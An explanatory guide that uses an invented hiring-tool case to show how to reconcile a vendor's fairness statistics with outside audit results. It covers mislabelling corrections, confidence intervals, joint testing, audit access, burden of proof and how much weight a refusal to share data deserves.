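The vendor inferred race from names and postcodes. Some of its finance applicants had also stated their race. Among these, 95% of the people it had labelled white were white and 80% of those it had labelled Black were Black. With the formula for mislabelling, the corrected gap is

$$\frac{9.75}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = 13 \text{ points}$$

The corrected selection rates are 60% and 47%, and the ratio is 0.78. The vendor's own records now also put the tool below 0.8.

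The accuracy figures have to come from finance applicants because, where fewer Black people apply, a larger share of those labelled Black will usually be mislabelled. This is why the restriction to finance jobs comes earlier. The result is also sensitive to these figures, since the corrected gap would be 15 points if only 70% of the people labelled Black were Black, and 11.5 points if 90% were. All of these results assume that the labelling errors are unrelated to who gets a recommendation.

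To check this assumption, the outsider should ask for a table that compares inferred with stated race, split by outcome. If the company refuses, published accuracy figures for the same method in a similar population can give a range of corrected figures, though not a single one.

The researchers need to check their labels too, by showing that people read the invented names as they intended.

### Compare the intervals

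Intervals are calculated after the corrections because a correction also magnifies chance error. The formula for two separate groups gives the researchers' gap of 15 points a 95% interval of about 8 to 22, which includes the vendor's corrected gap of 13 points. The true interval is probably narrower because the same 400 applications carried both names, though its width depends on how many pairs had different outcomes. Even in the narrowest case, where the tool never preferred the Black-sounding name, the interval would be 11.5 to 18.5, which includes 13.

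The vendor's figure is uncertain too. Its interval is about 6.5 to 19.5, even if the accuracy figures are exactly right. To compare two independent gaps properly, one should calculate an interval for the difference between them:

$$(g_1 - g_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

Here *g* is each gap and *SE* is its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. The standard errors are about 3.5 points for the researchers' gap and 3.3 for the vendor's, so the 2-point difference between the gaps has a margin of about 9 points either way. The figures are compatible, but the true gaps could differ by as much as 11 points.

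The reconciliation so far looks like this:

| Vendor's figure | Impact ratio | Gap | Still to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs, as published | 0.90 | 5.6 points | 9.4 points |
| Finance jobs only | 0.84 | 9.75 points | 5.25 points |
| Corrected for mislabelling | 0.78 | 13 points | 2 points |

Grouping accounts for about 4 points of the original disagreement and mislabelling for about 3. This split depends partly on the order of the steps. If the vendor had first corrected the pooled figure for mislabelling, using the same accuracy rates, mislabelling would have accounted for about 2 points and grouping for 5 to 6.

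The outsider should ask for the sample sizes and the number of people who applied more than once. Without the company's sample sizes, an outsider can't calculate a confidence interval for its figure and shouldn't call the two figures consistent or contradictory. If the samples are too small, more data may help. The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), allowed evidence from a longer period, or from employers elsewhere who used the same procedure in the same way under similar circumstances.

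### Why this agreement is not proof

The two designs ask different questions, because the researchers compared identical applications and the vendor's records compare real people. Very different explanations can produce the vendor's 13 points:

| | Unequal treatment of equal applications | Different qualifications | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 15 points | −2 points | 13 points |
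| Explanation B | 5 points | 8 points | 13 points |

Under explanation A, the tool treats real applicants as it treated the invented ones, and Black applicants are slightly better qualified by the tool's criteria. Under explanation B, names matter less for real applicants, perhaps because many of their names don't signal race, and most of the gap comes from something else the tool rewards. Hiding names might remove the whole disadvantage under A but would leave most of it under B, and the employer would then have to ask whether the tool's criteria are relevant to the job.

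The agreement does establish, more narrowly, that the vendor can no longer cite 0.90 as evidence against the researchers' result for finance jobs and that the researchers can't say the vendor miscalculated.

### Design a measurement together

To separate these explanations, the two sides need to take both measurements on the same applications. They could do it like this:

1. They fix the version, the pass mark, the measures and the analysis in writing before anyone sees a result.
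2. A third party collects the next 2,500 finance applications and asks the applicants to state their race.
3. The third party runs each application through the tool three times, once unchanged, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name.
4. Both sides publish the counts, whatever they show.

The unchanged applications give the impact ratio for real applicants, and the other two runs show the effect of the name. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error for that effect would be less than 3 points. If only 500 of the real applicants were Black, the margin for the racial gap among real applicants would be larger, at about 5 points.

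Using new applications prevents either side from choosing data that suit it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) proposes a similar approach for lawsuits, in which the plaintiff and the defendant would each build a model and a court could compare the two on test data that neither side had seen.

#### What access to ask for

A joint test of this kind doesn't require the tool's code. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models with known gaps between two groups, then trained neural networks to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 of the model's answers. When these networks were reasonably large, more answers reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, whereas seeing the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3. The likely reason is that a gap in outcomes is a property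 of the model's answers. That reason applies more widely, although the models in the study were artificial and had only five inputs.

This changes if the company might cheat. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes answered the auditor with the model's output for a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could detect this no better than by guessing, and access to the model's internal calculations helped the most. In a dispute over hiring software, an outsider could guard against special treatment more simply by sending some test applications through an ordinary client's account without telling the vendor.

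#### Combining inside and outside evidence

Research on auditing supports using both kinds of evidence. Solarova and colleagues point out that document reviews can cover a company's whole organisation, while tests with simulated users cover only how its algorithms behave. Imana and colleagues suggest that test ads like theirs could strengthen the paid review of Meta's housing ads.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a precedent from the US car industry, where manufacturers verify their own fuel economy figures and the Environmental Protection Agency audits them. In finance, public bodies such as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board also oversee the auditors. AI auditing has few such checks. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor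 and that more than two-thirds divided the evaluation among several parties.

Joint measurements also call for caution, because a vendor that helps to run the test as well as design it is partly auditing itself. The third party should therefore run the test and hold the data.

Cost is another likely objection. Cen, Ismael and Zheng describe an employment discrimination case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, that dealt with this problem. The judge had the parties sample some backup tapes to estimate what a full search would be worth, then ordered the search and made the plaintiff pay part of the cost. A vendor and its critics could start with a few hundred applications and share the expense.

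If the vendor refuses a joint test, researchers can ask people who have applied for finance jobs to donate their CVs and state their race, then run the CVs through a client's account. The volunteers may not be typical applicants, but their CVs would be more realistic than invented ones.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Sometimes a gap remains after all this, or there is too little data to settle the matter. The conclusion then depends on what people assume by default. Cen and Alur show that a statistical test contains such an assumption. An auditor who presumes that a tool complies will fail it only if the evidence rules out compliance, while one who presumes a violation will pass it only if the evidence rules one out.

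The table applies both presumptions to the 0.8 threshold. In every row, the tool recommends 60% of the most-selected group:

| Measured ratio | Applicants per group | 95% interval | If the auditor presumes compliance | If the auditor presumes a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 400 | 0.66–0.86 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.75 | 4,000 | 0.72–0.78 | Fail | Fail |
| 0.90 | 300 | 0.78–1.03 | Pass | Fail |
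| 0.90 | 4,000 | 0.87–0.94 | Pass | Pass |

A company with a bad tool benefits from supplying little data if auditors presume compliance, while a company with a good tool benefits from supplying a lot if they presume a violation. Cen and Alur apply this to New York's audit law, which doesn't specify which presumption auditors should use. They also note that a test can't provide statistically significant evidence for the assumption it starts from. A company that reports "no significant disparity" therefore hasn't shown that its tool is fair.

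There are good arguments for putting the burden of proof on the critic. Anyone can make an accusation, and the company may have to spend a lot to answer it. A critic who tests enough jobs will find some disparities by chance, and no company can prove that a gap is exactly zero. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* adds that when an algorithm uses few variables and the data are accessible, plaintiffs can easily search for a fairer alternative.

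The main argument for making the company reconcile the two figures is that it has the records and can change the system. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a reasonable search for a fairer version of an algorithm is relatively unobtrusive for the company that built it. The company also often advertises its fairness, and it seems reasonable to expect evidence for a claim that helps sell a product.

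In US employment law, the burden of proof starts with the plaintiff and then moves to the employer. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that it returns to the plaintiff if the employer shows business necessity. The Justice Department wants to make the employer's part easier. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, the department argues in a legal opinion that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", a standard that former leaders of the agency reject. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't change the law.

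Splitting the burden of proof also makes sense outside court. The critic should have to state a clear question and show a gap larger than chance would explain. The company should then have to explain the gap or release the counts needed to check it. In the invented case, the researchers have shown such a gap, and the vendor's corrected records support their finding. The vendor should now show which criteria cause the gap and whether they matter for the job.

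### How much weight a refusal deserves

A company that refuses access may be hiding a disparity, but it may also be protecting trade secrets or applicants' privacy. A refusal is weaker evidence of a disparity if companies with nothing to hide would often refuse the same request.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's records show a disparity, and that 90% of companies with a disparity would refuse a request for data. If 70% of companies without one would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a disparity only to 56%. If only 20% of companies without one would refuse, a refusal raises it to 82%. Nearly every vendor would refuse to hand over its source code, so that refusal is weak evidence of a disparity. Refusing to provide a table of recommendations by job and race is more suspicious, because the table reveals few secrets and takes little work to produce. An outsider should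 therefore request only the data needed to answer the question.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng propose a similar principle for courts. They divide a request's benefit to the person asking by its risk to the company, and require the ratio to be at least as high as for the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged harm. In a hiring case, that minimum might be the ability to query the system, details of how the employer uses it and possibly a sample of applications. Suppose this access has a benefit worth $200,000 and a risk of $50,000, a ratio of 4. A table of counts with a benefit of $100,000 and a risk of $5,000 would pass, with a ratio of 20. The full model, with a benefit of $300,000 and a risk of $1 million, would fail, with a ratio of 0.3. The test's weakness is that the company supplies much of the information about risk and has a reason to exaggerate it.

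Giving refusals no weight would also be a mistake. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which a claimant can't justify a request for evidence without seeing the evidence. They examined 24 proceedings in which defendants wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA from crime scenes. Courts declined to order the code's release in 21 of them. In one of those 21, the court relied partly on published validation studies. A New Jersey court that did order access pointed out that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies submitted to it.

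Some legal rules let a decision-maker draw conclusions from missing evidence. Under the 1978 guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, federal agencies could infer adverse impact if an employer had failed to keep the required data and a group was underrepresented in the job compared with the labour market. The EEOC may no longer be able to do this, since it voted in December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards. The second condition is still sensible for readers, because a company's refusal to share data should only strengthen a case that already has some evidence.

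Critics' figures also deserve less weight if the researchers won't release their test applications, or at least the counts, because the company can't check their work. This is true even if they have good reasons for withholding the data, such as the privacy of volunteers.

### When the outside figure is the weaker one

An outside measurement isn't necessarily better than the company's, even though outsiders have less to lose from an unfavourable result. An outside figure is weaker if it comes from a small sample, an old version of the system or a task that customers don't use it for. Amazon reasonably objected that a test of guessing people's sex didn't measure how well its software matched faces. Complaints can also suggest a disparity that a fuller investigation doesn't confirm, as happened with the Apple Card.

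Companies prefer to publish good results, while researchers and journalists probably find it easier to publish bad ones. If a team tests 20 tools and reports only the worst, its figure will usually exaggerate that tool's problem. A plan published before the test helps to rule this out.

In the invented case, the vendor could fairly discount the researchers' figure if the test CVs looked nothing like those of real finance applicants, or if the researchers had tested a free demonstration version. It could also overturn the result with a larger paired test of its own, if outsiders could check it. Publishing the pooled ratio again would not overturn the result, however many applicants it covered.

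### A checklist for readers

A reader who has only a press release and a critical study can still check a good deal:

1. Write out both claims with the outcome, groups, people, period and version. Mark every part you had to guess.
2. Check whether both sides tested the same version. If they didn't, neither figure refutes the other.
3. See whether the company combined different jobs, places or years. A good overall figure can hide a bad one.
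4. Look for the number of people in each group and the number selected. If both are there, calculate the rates, the gap and the ratio yourself.
5. Find out how each side determined race or sex, and how many people it left out because it didn't know.
6. Compare the difference between the two gaps with its margin of error. If you can't calculate the margin, don't assume that the figures conflict or agree.
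7. Check whether the study compared real people or identical applications with different names. A tool can pass one test and fail the other.
8. Look at what the critics asked the company for and what it refused. Refusing a table of counts should count against it more than refusing its source code.
9. If important parts are still unknown, conclude that you can't tell yet, and note which missing number would settle it.
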